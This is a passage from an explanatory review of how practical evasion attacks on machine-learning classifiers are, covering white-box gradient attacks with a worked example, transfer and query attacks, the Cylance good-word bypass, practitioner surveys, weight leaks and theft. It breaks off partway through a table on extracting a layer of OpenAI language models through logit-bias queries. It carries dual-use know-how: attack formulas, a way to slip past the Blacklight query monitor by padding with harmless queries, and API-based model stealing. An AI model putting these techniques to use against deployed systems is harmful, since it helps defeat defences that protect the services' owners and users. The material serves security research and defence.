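# How practical are evasion attacks? White-box access and black-box transfer of adversarial examples

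## Evasion attacks and the attacker's knowledge

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained machine-learning model gives the wrong output for it. The model is already in service, and the attacker controls only its input, such as an email, photograph, sound recording or program file. Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning. The altered input is an adversarial example if it keeps its real content or function, so that a person still reads the same sales pitch or the malicious program still runs.

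Spam is an old, everyday example of evasion. A statistical spam filter learns from sorted mail which words turn up more often in spam and which in legitimate messages, then adds up that evidence for each new message. Spammers respond by misspelling words that suggest spam and padding the message with innocent ones. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* studied padding in 2005, when it was already among the most common tricks. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), they found that padding with random or merely common words failed against a naïve Bayes filter, a simple type that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. To work, the padding has to consist of words that the filter counts as signs of legitimate mail, and the spammer has to find out or guess which words those are.

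When filters got better at catching spam text, spammers moved the text into images. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates this trick to 2005. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that reads text in images, and spammers then added noise to the images to make the text harder for the software to read. Much of this was guesswork, but spammers lose almost nothing when they guess wrong.

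### The formula, and what the weights are for

Write x for the original input as a list of numbers (pixel brightnesses, say, or word counts), f for the model and y for the right answer. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. This attack is untargeted, since any wrong answer counts as a success. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong answer t, so the condition becomes f(x + δ) = t. The two kinds of attack are the same for a spam filter, which has only two possible answers.

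How the size of a change is measured depends on the input. For images it is often the largest change to any single pixel; for email it could be the number of words the spammer adds or swaps. Biggio, Corona and colleagues argue in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013) that the measure should reflect the attacker's effort. They also argue that the attacker should do more than cross the decision boundary, which is all the formula requires. A defender can stop an input that barely crosses it by shifting the threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker uses the rest of the allowed change to make the model confidently wrong.

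A model can be seen as a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers in that chain that training sets, and its architecture is the plan for combining them. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is on a given input. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker who has the weights can instead keep them fixed and change the input to raise the loss. The gradient shows which way to change each input value by giving the rate at which the loss rises when that value increases slightly. Computing the gradient exactly requires the weights and the architecture, but not the training data.

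### A worked example with four inputs

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a very cheap way to use the gradient, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the loss, ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. Every input value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

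A hypothetical spam filter has four inputs, each between 0 and 1. The filter multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, subtracts 0.4, and blocks the message if the total is above zero. The attacker's perturbation budget is ε = 0.1.

| Input | Weight | Original value | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | +2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Everyday office words | −1 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
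| Links | +3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Quoted text from an earlier exchange | −2 | 0.7 | +0.1 | 0.8 |

The original message scores 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.5 − 1.4 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the filter blocks it. The usual loss for a classifier of this kind, when the right answer is "spam", is ln(1 + e^(−score)). Its gradient at this message is about (−0.76, +0.38, −1.13, +0.76), which is the list of weights multiplied by a negative constant. Multiplying the signs of the gradient by 0.1 gives the column of changes. The new score is 1.0 − 0.5 + 1.2 − 1.6 − 0.4 = −0.3, so the filter lets the message through, although no input has moved by more than a tenth of its range.

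A spammer without the weights could raise or lower each input by 0.1 at random, but only two of the sixteen possible combinations bring the score below zero.

The advantage of knowing the weights over guessing grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, the informed change shifts the score by ε·m·n (here 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 0.8). Random changes mostly cancel out, shifting the score by roughly ε·m·√n if the weights are all of similar size. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 inputs, so at the same budget the informed change is about √784 = 28 times stronger than the random one.

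Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on altered ones, at a budget of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. That budget is large for photographs, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them easily. On a linear model, the method finds the most damaging change the budget allows. On a deep network it only approximates that change, because the gradient shifts as the input moves, but one step at the same budget still made a small neural network misclassify 89.4% of digits. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient at each one, and pull the input back whenever the total change exceeds the budget. Biggio and colleagues used this approach in 2013, and projected gradient descent, now a standard white-box attack on neural networks,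 follows the same pattern.

### A scale of knowledge

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues as AI 100-2, sorts attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker, like the one in the example, has full knowledge of the system, including any defences around the model. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to send inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between, and might know the architecture but not the weights, or might know how the system turns a raw file into numbers and have data similar to the training set.

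On NIST's general scale, an attacker who has the weights but not the training data is grey-box. Computing the gradient does not require the training data, though, and for white-box evasion the same document requires only knowledge of the architecture and the parameters (the weights). Most work on evasion uses "white-box" in that narrower sense, and so does the table.

| What the attacker has | Name | What the attacker can do |
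|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture, with or without the training data | White-box | Compute the target's exact gradients |
| Architecture, feature design or similar data, but no weights | Grey-box | Compute the gradients of a close imitation |
| No internals, but answers to chosen inputs | Black-box, with queries | Search by trial and error, or train an imitation on the answers |
| No internals and no answers | Black-box, without queries | Craft on some other model for the same task and hope |

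Biggio and Roli observe that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows what the system is for, and so roughly what data went into it, and must have some idea which changes to an input could affect the output. Their example is a malware detector that runs each program and monitors its behaviour. Padding a program with code that never executes will not change that detector's output, and an attacker needs at least a vague knowledge of how the detector works to avoid wasting effort on such changes.

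An attacker can produce a working adversarial example in three ways. An attacker who has the target model's weights can follow its gradient. Without the weights, the attacker can craft the example on a surrogate model and use it against the target. This transfer attack succeeds when the two models have learned similar boundaries between classes. The attacker can also use a query attack, which searches for an example by sending inputs to the target and observing its outputs. The last two methods combine well because the target's outputs can label the surrogate's training data.

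### First reports

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed closely by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email fooled linear spam filters and left the message readable. They object to the common practice of dating it to the work on deep networks in 2013 and 2014. Vassilev and colleagues go back further than 2004, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. In 2013, two groups independently introduced the use of gradients to attack models more complicated than a weighted sum.

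Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files that counted keywords in the file's structure. Removing an embedded object tends to corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to a limit. The researchers set each detector to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. An attacker with full knowledge of a linear detector could evade it almost every time by adding five to ten keywords. Neural networks held up better against the plain attack because their gradient was close to zero far from the decision boundary, which stalled the search. Adding a term that pulled the file towards known harmless examples allowed many of the stalled searches to continue.

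In the next experiment, the attacker did not have the weights but knew the features and the type of classifier. The attacker also had 100 sample files labelled by the target, a fifth as many as in the original training set. Attacks crafted on a surrogate trained on those files worked only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge. This is early and striking evidence that keeping the weights secret may not protect a model much, but the conditions favoured the attacker. This grey-box setting was close to white-box, because the surrogate was the same type of model as the target, used the same features, and was trained on data from the same source.

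Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a study of image classifiers. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network output a chosen wrong class, rather than fixing a budget for the change in advance. On photographs, the changes were often too small for a person to see. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some with a different architecture and some trained on different data. The rate was often low for the smallest changes and much higher when the researchers enlarged them. An attacker without access to the weights can therefore expect either more failed attempts or a more visible alteration.

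A year later Goodfellow and colleagues measured transfer between two digit classifiers, one ordinary and one hardened by adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data. Examples crafted on the ordinary network fooled that network 89.4% of the time and the hardened one 19.6% of the time. In the other direction, examples crafted on the hardened network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. Unexpectedly, examples crafted with the hardened network's own gradient fooled it only 17.9% of the time, slightly less often than those transferred from the ordinary network. White-box access sets the upper limit on damage only if the attacker uses it well, and a single gradient step evidently did not find the worst inputs within the perturbation budget.

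### The dispute over access

Researchers began to question the white-box assumption early in the field's history. Dalvi and colleagues had assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and asked how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to attack it. Twenty years later, Vassilev and colleagues write that white-box attacks "operate under very strong assumptions", and give worst-case testing as the main reason to study them. They call black-box attacks "the most practical", meaning that the attacker needs only the interface open to any user. This does not establish how often the attacks succeed.

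Skeptics go further and argue that if real attackers seldom have the weights, experiments in which the attacker has them overstate the danger to deployed systems, and defences built to survive those experiments may be a poor use of money. People who take the threat seriously reply that weights are often easy to obtain, and that an attacker with a decent surrogate model or enough queries can do without them.

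Each reply could be right even if the others are wrong. If attacks built on surrogate models work nearly as well as attacks using the real weights, keeping the weights secret gives a defender little protection, however hard they are to steal. But if transfer usually fails, and queries are slow or easy to notice, the attack is roughly as hard as getting the weights. The disagreement therefore depends on how hard it is to get white-box access to a given system and how far the attack success rate falls without it, and people can measure both.

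## The argument that white-box evasion is impractical

Most owners of machine-learning models keep the weights private, which is why *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks "unrealistic against most real-world systems". Skeptics add that an attacker who did get the weights would have easier ways to do the same harm, and that simple tricks already work well enough. They also object that researchers give their hypothetical attacker privileges a real defender would deny, and impose rules a real attacker would ignore. These claims rest on different evidence, and some are much stronger than others.

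### Easier ways to do the same harm

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies have no immediate need for models hardened against adversarial examples. They discuss an attack on medical imaging that other researchers proposed, in which small changes to a scan reverse a model's cancer diagnosis. The attacker would have to reach the scan, alter it without anyone noticing, and know the model in full. Someone with that much access could edit the patient's record instead. Raff and colleagues also consider it easier for malware authors to get past antivirus software with off-the-shelf "packing" tools, which scramble a program's contents, than by crafting an adversarial example.

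They rate nine combinations of attack and attacker knowledge for an average company. In their table, "inversion" means recovering training data or model details from the model's behaviour.

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and model stealing | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

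"Realistic" attacks have a reasonable chance of success. "Impractical" attacks are possible, but the information they require would cost the attacker too much. "Solvable" attacks have good remedies other than a hardened model, and "unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the company is negligent. Raff and colleagues put the probability of white-box evasion at about zero, compared with "low" for black-box and "medium" for grey-box evasion. They base these values on their own judgement of each scenario and use them in a break-even model of when hardening pays. Although they dismiss white-box evasion for most companies, they treat evasion without the weights as a real risk.

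The argument that attackers have easier alternatives depends on what else they can access. Raff and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the model and its defences and has a copy of the training data. Such an attacker has probably broken into the company and does have better options than evasion. But computing a gradient requires only the weights and the architecture. If a hospital used a model with published weights, an outsider could have both without having access to patient records. The scan example also assumes that the attacker must tamper with someone else's files. A dishonest clinic could alter its own scans before sending them to an insurer's model, but would have no way to edit the insurer's database.

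Raff and colleagues accept that the argument fails in some cases. After a data theft, a hardened model can serve as a second line of defence. Hardening also matters when a company ships the model to users, who can take the software apart. The paper's example is the antivirus product Cylance, which used a whitelist to avoid false alarms. Outsiders could reverse-engineer the list from the product and paste strings from it into malicious files, which the detector then classified as harmless. The same trick, known as a good-word attack, had earlier been used against spam filters. Raff and colleagues call hardening one of the few workable remedies.

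They also single out governments, which face hostile states with large budgets; banks, where a successful attack pays well; and successful suppliers of models that other companies build into their products. They expect the risk to grow for everyone else. As companies close ordinary security holes, evasion "will eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector", and they recommend that companies plan for it.

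### What attackers do instead

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for gradient-based evasion outside the laboratory and found very little. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The authors, who include employees of Meta and Norton, then drew on three cases from industry.

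Spammers on Facebook mostly use bots and fake or stolen accounts. A single spam post earns almost nothing, so they have to post a great deal. Facebook therefore checks first for automation, then for illegitimate accounts, then for unusual patterns of activity, and finally for forbidden content. The deep-learning classifiers that researchers like to attack are used mostly in that last layer. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible, and may get different responses to the same post. A patient spammer who imitates ordinary users would be harder to catch, but Apruzzese and colleagues expect few to bother because the return is poor. Gradient attacks would therefore earn spammers little on Facebook, but the case includes no count of how often anyone has tried them.

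More direct evidence comes from an unnamed security company whose detector examines images of web pages for signs of phishing, such as a copied logo. Among pages imitating the 40 websites that phishers targeted most in July 2022, the researchers found 9,174 that the detector had marked as uncertain. Two of them reviewed about 4,600 of these pages, stopping when they had found 100 possible adversarial examples. The phishers had changed the style of the imitated company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo or other elements on 20, and left out the name on 16. Many of these tricks stop software from reading text in an image, as spammers' tricks did in 2005, and none of them requires a gradient.

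The sample contains only pages that made the detector uncertain, which is a serious weakness. Biggio and colleagues had argued years earlier that a sensible attacker keeps changing the input until the model is confidently wrong, and the sample would have excluded any phishing page that achieved this.

The last case is a contest that technology companies organised in 2021. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to rewrite the underlying code, without changing how the pages looked, so that seven detectors would let them through. They could submit pages and see each detector's estimate of the probability of phishing. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors:

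| Place | Queries | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two Kaspersky scientists, relying on expert knowledge of web pages; finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Finished on day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | One person; finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The contest showed that skilled people can beat commercial-style detectors with a few hundred queries and no access to the weights. It did not test white-box attacks, since nobody had the weights. It also did not show that expert tinkering beats automated search when queries are unlimited. The winners had planned to train a copy of the detectors from the detectors' outputs, which takes many queries, but they changed their plan because the contest ranked successful teams by how few queries they used.

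Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made the economic argument in an online exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reprint. He wrote that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no shared trace for defenders to block, whereas computing an adversarial example is cheap. Battista Biggio replied that he and his colleagues had wanted to show that some detector designs were much less secure than others, not to beat a whole antivirus pipeline. He thought that finding such blind spots helped raise the attacker's costs.

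The lack of observed gradient attacks means little if victims could not recognise one. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that only the attacker could say for certain how an evasive page was made. Suppose investigators recognise one gradient-built input in ten. If five such inputs reach them, they have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing all five. If fifty do, the chance of missing them all drops to 0.5%. On these made-up but generous numbers, the lack of observed attacks is good evidence against widespread use, but poor evidence against occasional use by careful attackers.

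Many potential victims are poorly prepared to notice an attack. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models. After attacking Microsoft's systems as an internal tester, Anderson concluded that access control and permissions still mattered most, which supports the skeptics' view of what to prioritise.

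Later papers have repeated the claim about gradients more often than they have tested it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both cite Apruzzese and co-authors for the claim that no attacker is known to compute gradients. The 2026 paper also gives reasons specific to software that monitors networks for intruders. Outsiders cannot normally query such a system, and an attacker cannot freely change the measurements it uses because they constrain one another.

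An attacker can also exploit the same weakness without gradients, which mainly shorten the search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best.

### Privileges that a defender would deny

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers skip the hard part of an attack. Its main example is a 2023 paper by Xu and colleagues on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants to open a patient's record without good reason and makes extra requests to disguise the improper one. Xu and colleagues assumed the attacker had white-box access to the detector and knew all or part of the hospital's access log.

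Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get the security department's model. Xu and colleagues had suggested that an attacker could infer its details by querying it, but medical staff would not normally see its outputs either, and a burst of strange queries would attract attention. A member of the IT staff might have the necessary access, but could then bypass the detector entirely. The easier-alternative argument works well again here because the target is an internal system with few privileged users.

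Access to the log is another obstacle. With the full log, the attacker hid the improper request 77% of the time and the disguising requests 100% of the time. With part of it, those rates fell to 70% and 25%. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that 30% of a week's log is about 24,700 requests, while a doctor who saw 20 patients every day would see only 140 in a week. Patients seen are a crude stand-in for records opened, but even ten times as many would leave a large gap. Still, partial knowledge barely reduced the attacker's success in hiding the improper request, and mostly made the disguising requests easier to detect.

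They then examined four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In three, the attackers could query the model as often as they liked, and in the fourth, a leak had exposed the model. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that defenders have neglected reconnaissance, the stage when an attacker studies the target, and that ordinary security monitoring could disrupt it.

To see how visible that stage is, they attacked a small image classifier in 100 trials per setting. A monitor called Blacklight stored the last 50 queries and raised an alarm when a new query closely resembled one of them. An attack succeeded if it fooled the classifier before the alarm went off. Projected gradient descent succeeded in 41 trials against an ordinary model and 7 against one hardened by adversarial training. Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs, succeeded in 24 and 13. The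 monitor raised no false alarms on more than 130,000 ordinary images and voice recordings. But an attacker who sent enough harmless queries between the suspicious ones that the monitor no longer had the earlier ones stored succeeded almost every time, though this took many more queries.

These figures are weak evidence about an attacker who has the weights, because in the experiment even the gradient attack ran through the monitored service. An attacker with a copy of the model would work on a private computer and send the defender only the finished input, so there would be no series of similar queries to detect. Eykholt and colleagues recognise that an attacker could also send ordinary-looking queries, train a surrogate on the answers and build the adversarial input offline. They accept that the black-box assumption is reasonable for any service that has to return answers to the public.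 Their objection is strongest for internal systems, such as the hospital's, that have no reason to do so.

They blame generous assumptions about attackers for the imbalance between research on attacks and research on defences. At two leading security conferences in 2023, they counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and 4 on defences. They argue that reviewers demand that a defence survive every conceivable attack, but accept attack papers that explain only vaguely how the attack would happen. The count fits that explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that good defences are hard to find.

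### Rules that an attacker can ignore

Most experiments limit how much the attacker may change an input, but real attackers don't have to obey this perturbation budget. The phishers in 2022 blurred logos so heavily that anyone could see it, and it often worked. Apruzzese and colleagues note that a limit on visible change makes little sense for malware. Nobody inspects a program's bytes by eye, so the attacker can change as many as necessary if the program still runs. They name an unpublished 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues as the closest earlier attempt to ask what this research means for real systems, though it dealt mostly with image recognition and deep learning.

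*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls resistance to small perturbations a "toy" problem on which a decade of work has made slow progress. This criticism should not reassure defenders, because a model that fails against tiny changes will not do better against an attacker who may make large ones, and a defence built for tiny changes may not help against other changes, such as a cropped logo.

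Contrived rules can also favour the attacker. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports attacks that directly alter the numbers a detector computes from network traffic. Real traffic may not be able to produce every altered set of numbers, so experiments like this can produce successes that no attacker could reproduce on a live network.

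### How often the conditions hold

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed people who build and run AI systems. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners answered an anonymous questionnaire of up to 43 questions, and 201 of these practitioners completed it. About half had models in production. The researchers asked whether a third party could see the training data, submit inputs, observe the outputs or access the model itself.

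Only 4.1% of respondents, about 11 people, described a system in which outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, as white-box evasion requires. The share rises to 34.6% if access to the model is not required. In the most common arrangement, at 32.8%, outsiders could submit inputs and see outputs but had no access to the model or the training data. In another 25.1%, outsiders had no access at all.

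Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that practitioners allowed with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed:

| Queries allowed or needed | Practitioners allowing this many | Attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

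The remaining practitioners did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are too generous to the attacker, because few systems set their limit at the number of queries most attacks need. But a system that allows 50,000 queries also allows 500, so the rows with higher limits should be counted too. Added together, the rows show that about 24% of practitioners permitted at least 1,000 queries, enough for ten of the eleven attacks.

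The survey is the best available check on the skeptics' claim about access, and it largely supports them on white-box access. It has limits, some of which Grosse and colleagues acknowledge. They asked only about access that companies give to outsiders, so the results leave out stolen or leaked models. They recruited through social media, personal contacts and online communities, and they counted every project equally, regardless of how many people it serves. Nobody attacked the systems, so the percentages measure how often outsiders have access, not how often attacks would succeed.

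Of the respondents, 48.1% said that they took a model from a third party and trained it further on their own data. The survey counts such a system as closed, but if the original model is public, an attacker can obtain a model closely related to the target without any access to the target itself.

### White-box tests as a worst case

The usual defence of white-box research is that it measures what could go wrong, whoever the attacker is. *Categorical Robustness Assessment* gives the standard reasoning that a white-box test puts an upper bound on vulnerability, so a model that withstands it will also resist weaker, black-box attacks. Engineers likewise test a bridge's strength with loads heavier than any traffic they expect.

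The reasoning holds only if the test finds the worst inputs. Some defences stop an attacker from calculating a useful gradient but don't fix the model's mistakes, so a standard white-box attack fails and the model looks safe. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and circumvented seven of them. Eykholt and colleagues trace the demanding standard for new defences to that paper, but its results also explain why reviewers became suspicious.

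In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) then tested two more defences. One shuffled some pixels and cleaned up the result, and the other removed noise with a separate neural network. With changes of at most 4/255 of the brightness range, existing white-box methods cut the accuracy of both defended models to zero. The original evaluations had shown protection only against attackers who did not know about the defence. Athalye and Carlini regard such protection as useless in practice, since any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present.

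They add that, in their experience, a defence that fails a white-box test tends to fail against black-box attackers too. If that is generally true, a white-box failure matters in practice even for a company whose weights are safe. But they cite only earlier work for this, and ran no black-box attacks on these two defences.

Eykholt and colleagues' own measurements show how wide the gap can be. They attacked an ordinary and an adversarially trained image classifier, allowing changes of up to 8/255 in each case:

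| Model | Accuracy without attack | Under white-box attack | Under black-box Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.07% | 2.25% | 42.67% |
| Adversarially trained | 82.60% | 51.59% | 81.32% |

The ordinary model did badly against both attacks, as Athalye and Carlini would expect. The hardened model lost 31 percentage points to the white-box attack and little more than one to the black-box attack. If the owner can keep the weights secret, the white-box figure would greatly overstate the damage from this query attack. The comparison does not include attacks crafted on a surrogate, which need no queries to the target.

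## What white-box access costs

Whether an owner can keep a model's weights secret depends mostly on where the weights are stored. Some developers publish them, some ship them to every customer inside a product, and others keep them on their own servers and return only the model's outputs. The cost of obtaining the weights ranges from almost nothing to the budget of a state intelligence operation.

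Researchers use "model stealing" to mean either copying a model's exact weights or building a surrogate that gives similar answers. Only an exact copy gives white-box access, because the attacker can use it to compute the target's own gradient.

### Weights that the developer publishes

If a product runs a published model unchanged, the attacker only has to find out which model it is and download the file. Some developers announce which model they use. Google, for example, published the weights of a classifier that Gmail uses to identify file types. Companies have good reason to reuse models, because training a conventional one can cost up to $100,000, according to figures cited by Raff and colleagues.

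Fine-tuning, which means training a published model further on new data, makes the attacker's copy inexact. How much protection this gives depends on which layers the company changes. Suppose it leaves most of the network alone and trains only a new final layer. The model's scores are then

z = W · g(x),

where g is the published part, which turns the input x into h numbers, and W is the private final layer. The attacker can compute g(x) for any input. If the service returns the raw scores z, each query gives one linear equation for every row of W, and h sufficiently different queries determine the whole layer. With h = 768, that is 768 queries. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, credit Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues with an attack of this kind in 2021. It turns partial knowledge into full white-box access. If the company has adjusted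 every layer, the method fails and the attacker has only a close relative of the target.

An attacker may be able to guess from small clues which published model a commercial model was built from. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) examines commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare passages. It presumes that Cohere started from a variant of BERT, a published language model, because Cohere's public tokenizer carried BERT's name. A tokenizer is the component that splits text into pieces. The paper recommends that sellers start from a model that outsiders could not guess.

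### Models inside products

Software that runs a model on the customer's machine must include a copy of the model. The good-word attack on Cylance's antivirus product began with such a copy. In 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered the product. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, they studied how the product turned a file into inputs for its model and found that it relied heavily on strings (pieces of text inside the file). The product also strongly favoured one video game, and they used strings from that game in the attack.

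Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) later identified the game as Rocket League and released the list of strings. Finding the weakness took specialist skill, but anyone with the list could then repeat the attack without understanding the model. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, judged that the attack took little effort because an attacker did not have to rewrite the malware.

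The reported success rates differ. TechTarget reports that Skylight's attack worked with all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT/CC cites success rates of about 85% from the outside report and 50% from Cylance's internal tests. Even 50% is high for an attack that consists of pasting text into a file.

BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, said it had designed the platform to accept updates easily. Skylight Cyber had not warned the company before publishing on 18 July (Loeb, 2019, *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*), so the company could not start on a repair before then. But Skylight reported that the attack still worked on the home edition on 7 September, seven weeks later.

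For *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun, Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 popular, new or recently updated Android apps from one US and two Chinese app stores. They found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) stored the models without encryption, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy them.

Encryption did not reliably protect the models, because an app has to decrypt its model before using it. The researchers ran the apps on their own device and searched the memory for the decrypted model. They automated this attack, which they describe as unsophisticated, and recovered 18 distinct models. Because developers often reuse one another's models, these 18 appeared in 347 apps, or 43% of those with protection. The paper's abstract gives a higher rate, 66%. Using the lower count, an attacker could obtain models from about 949 of the 1,468 apps, nearly two-thirds.

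The count includes models that nobody has much reason to fool, such as those in photo editors. But an attacker could profit from fooling others, which recognised identity cards, detected malware or checked that the camera was pointed at a live person and not a photograph. The data are also six years old, so they are weak evidence of how well app makers protect their models now. On any ordinary phone, though, the attacker still owns the device and can study it for weeks without sending the app's maker any queries.

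### Leaks and break-ins

Keeping a model on the company's servers removes that opportunity, but careless storage can restore it. In April 2020 Zack Whittaker reported in TechCrunch's *Security lapse exposed Clearview AI source code* that the face-recognition company Clearview AI had left a code repository open. The server was password-protected, but anyone could register as a new user. Mossab Hussein, of the security firm SpiderSilk, found the company's source code there, along with keys to cloud storage that held copies of its apps. Once someone had found the server, getting in took little money or skill.

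The Clearview case shows how easily someone can obtain leaked material, but the published account describes code, keys and apps, not the weights of the face-recognition model. Meta's language model LLaMA is a clearer case of leaked weights. Meta offered it to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum, where anyone could download them. However, an attacker can't count on a particular target's weights leaking.

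Deliberate theft costs more and carries a risk of prosecution. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the research institute RAND, identified 38 ways to steal the weights of an advanced AI model. They include bribing staff, exploiting software flaws and entering buildings. The report sorts attackers into five tiers of "operational capacity" (OC):

| Tier | Typical operation | People and time | Budget for the operation |
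|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber agency | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

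These budgets define classes of attacker and are not measured prices of a successful theft. The report pairs each tier with a level of security meant to stop it, so a company can decide which attackers it needs to keep out. The report concerns the most advanced models, whose owners have strong reasons to protect them. A small company's fraud detector could be within reach of an OC1 or OC2 attacker if the company leaves its storage open.

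The risk of theft also depends on the thief's motive. Raff and colleagues consider a model trained only on public data, with no personal information, an unlikely target because a competitor would gain little from stealing it. That reasoning holds for a thief who wants the model itself, but someone who wants to get fraudulent payments past it would value the weights even if the training data were ordinary. The expected proceeds would still have to cover the cost and risk of the break-in.

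### Copying weights through the answers

An attacker who cannot reach the file can try to work out its contents from the model's answers. Carlini and colleagues did this for one layer of several commercial language models, with OpenAI's permission. A language model scores every token (a word or fragment of a word) as a candidate for the next one. The last step has the same form as the fine-tuned classifier above,

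z = W · g(p),

except that the attacker does not know g. Here p is the prompt, g(p) is a list of h numbers from the earlier layers, and z is the list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary.

Vocabularies run to tens of thousands of tokens, while h is much smaller (1,024 in OpenAI's model ada). Every list of scores is a mixture of the same h columns of W. If the attacker collects the scores for more than h random prompts, the extra lists are combinations of earlier ones, so the attacker can find h by counting the independent lists. Factoring the collected scores with a standard method, the singular value decomposition, then gives W · G, where G is an unknown h-by-h matrix, so the attacker recovers the layer only up to an unknown mixing of its columns.

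OpenAI's service did not return all the scores. It gave the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let users add a bias to any token they chose. The researchers added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which lifted them into the top five beside a reference token, and then subtracted the bias from the result. Working through the vocabulary in this way gave them every score relative to the reference. The costs for four of the five models were:

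| OpenAI model | Cost of finding h | Queries for the whole layer | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | Under 20 million | $4, measured |
| babbage | $2 | Under 40 million | $12, measured |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | Under 400 million | $2,000, estimated |
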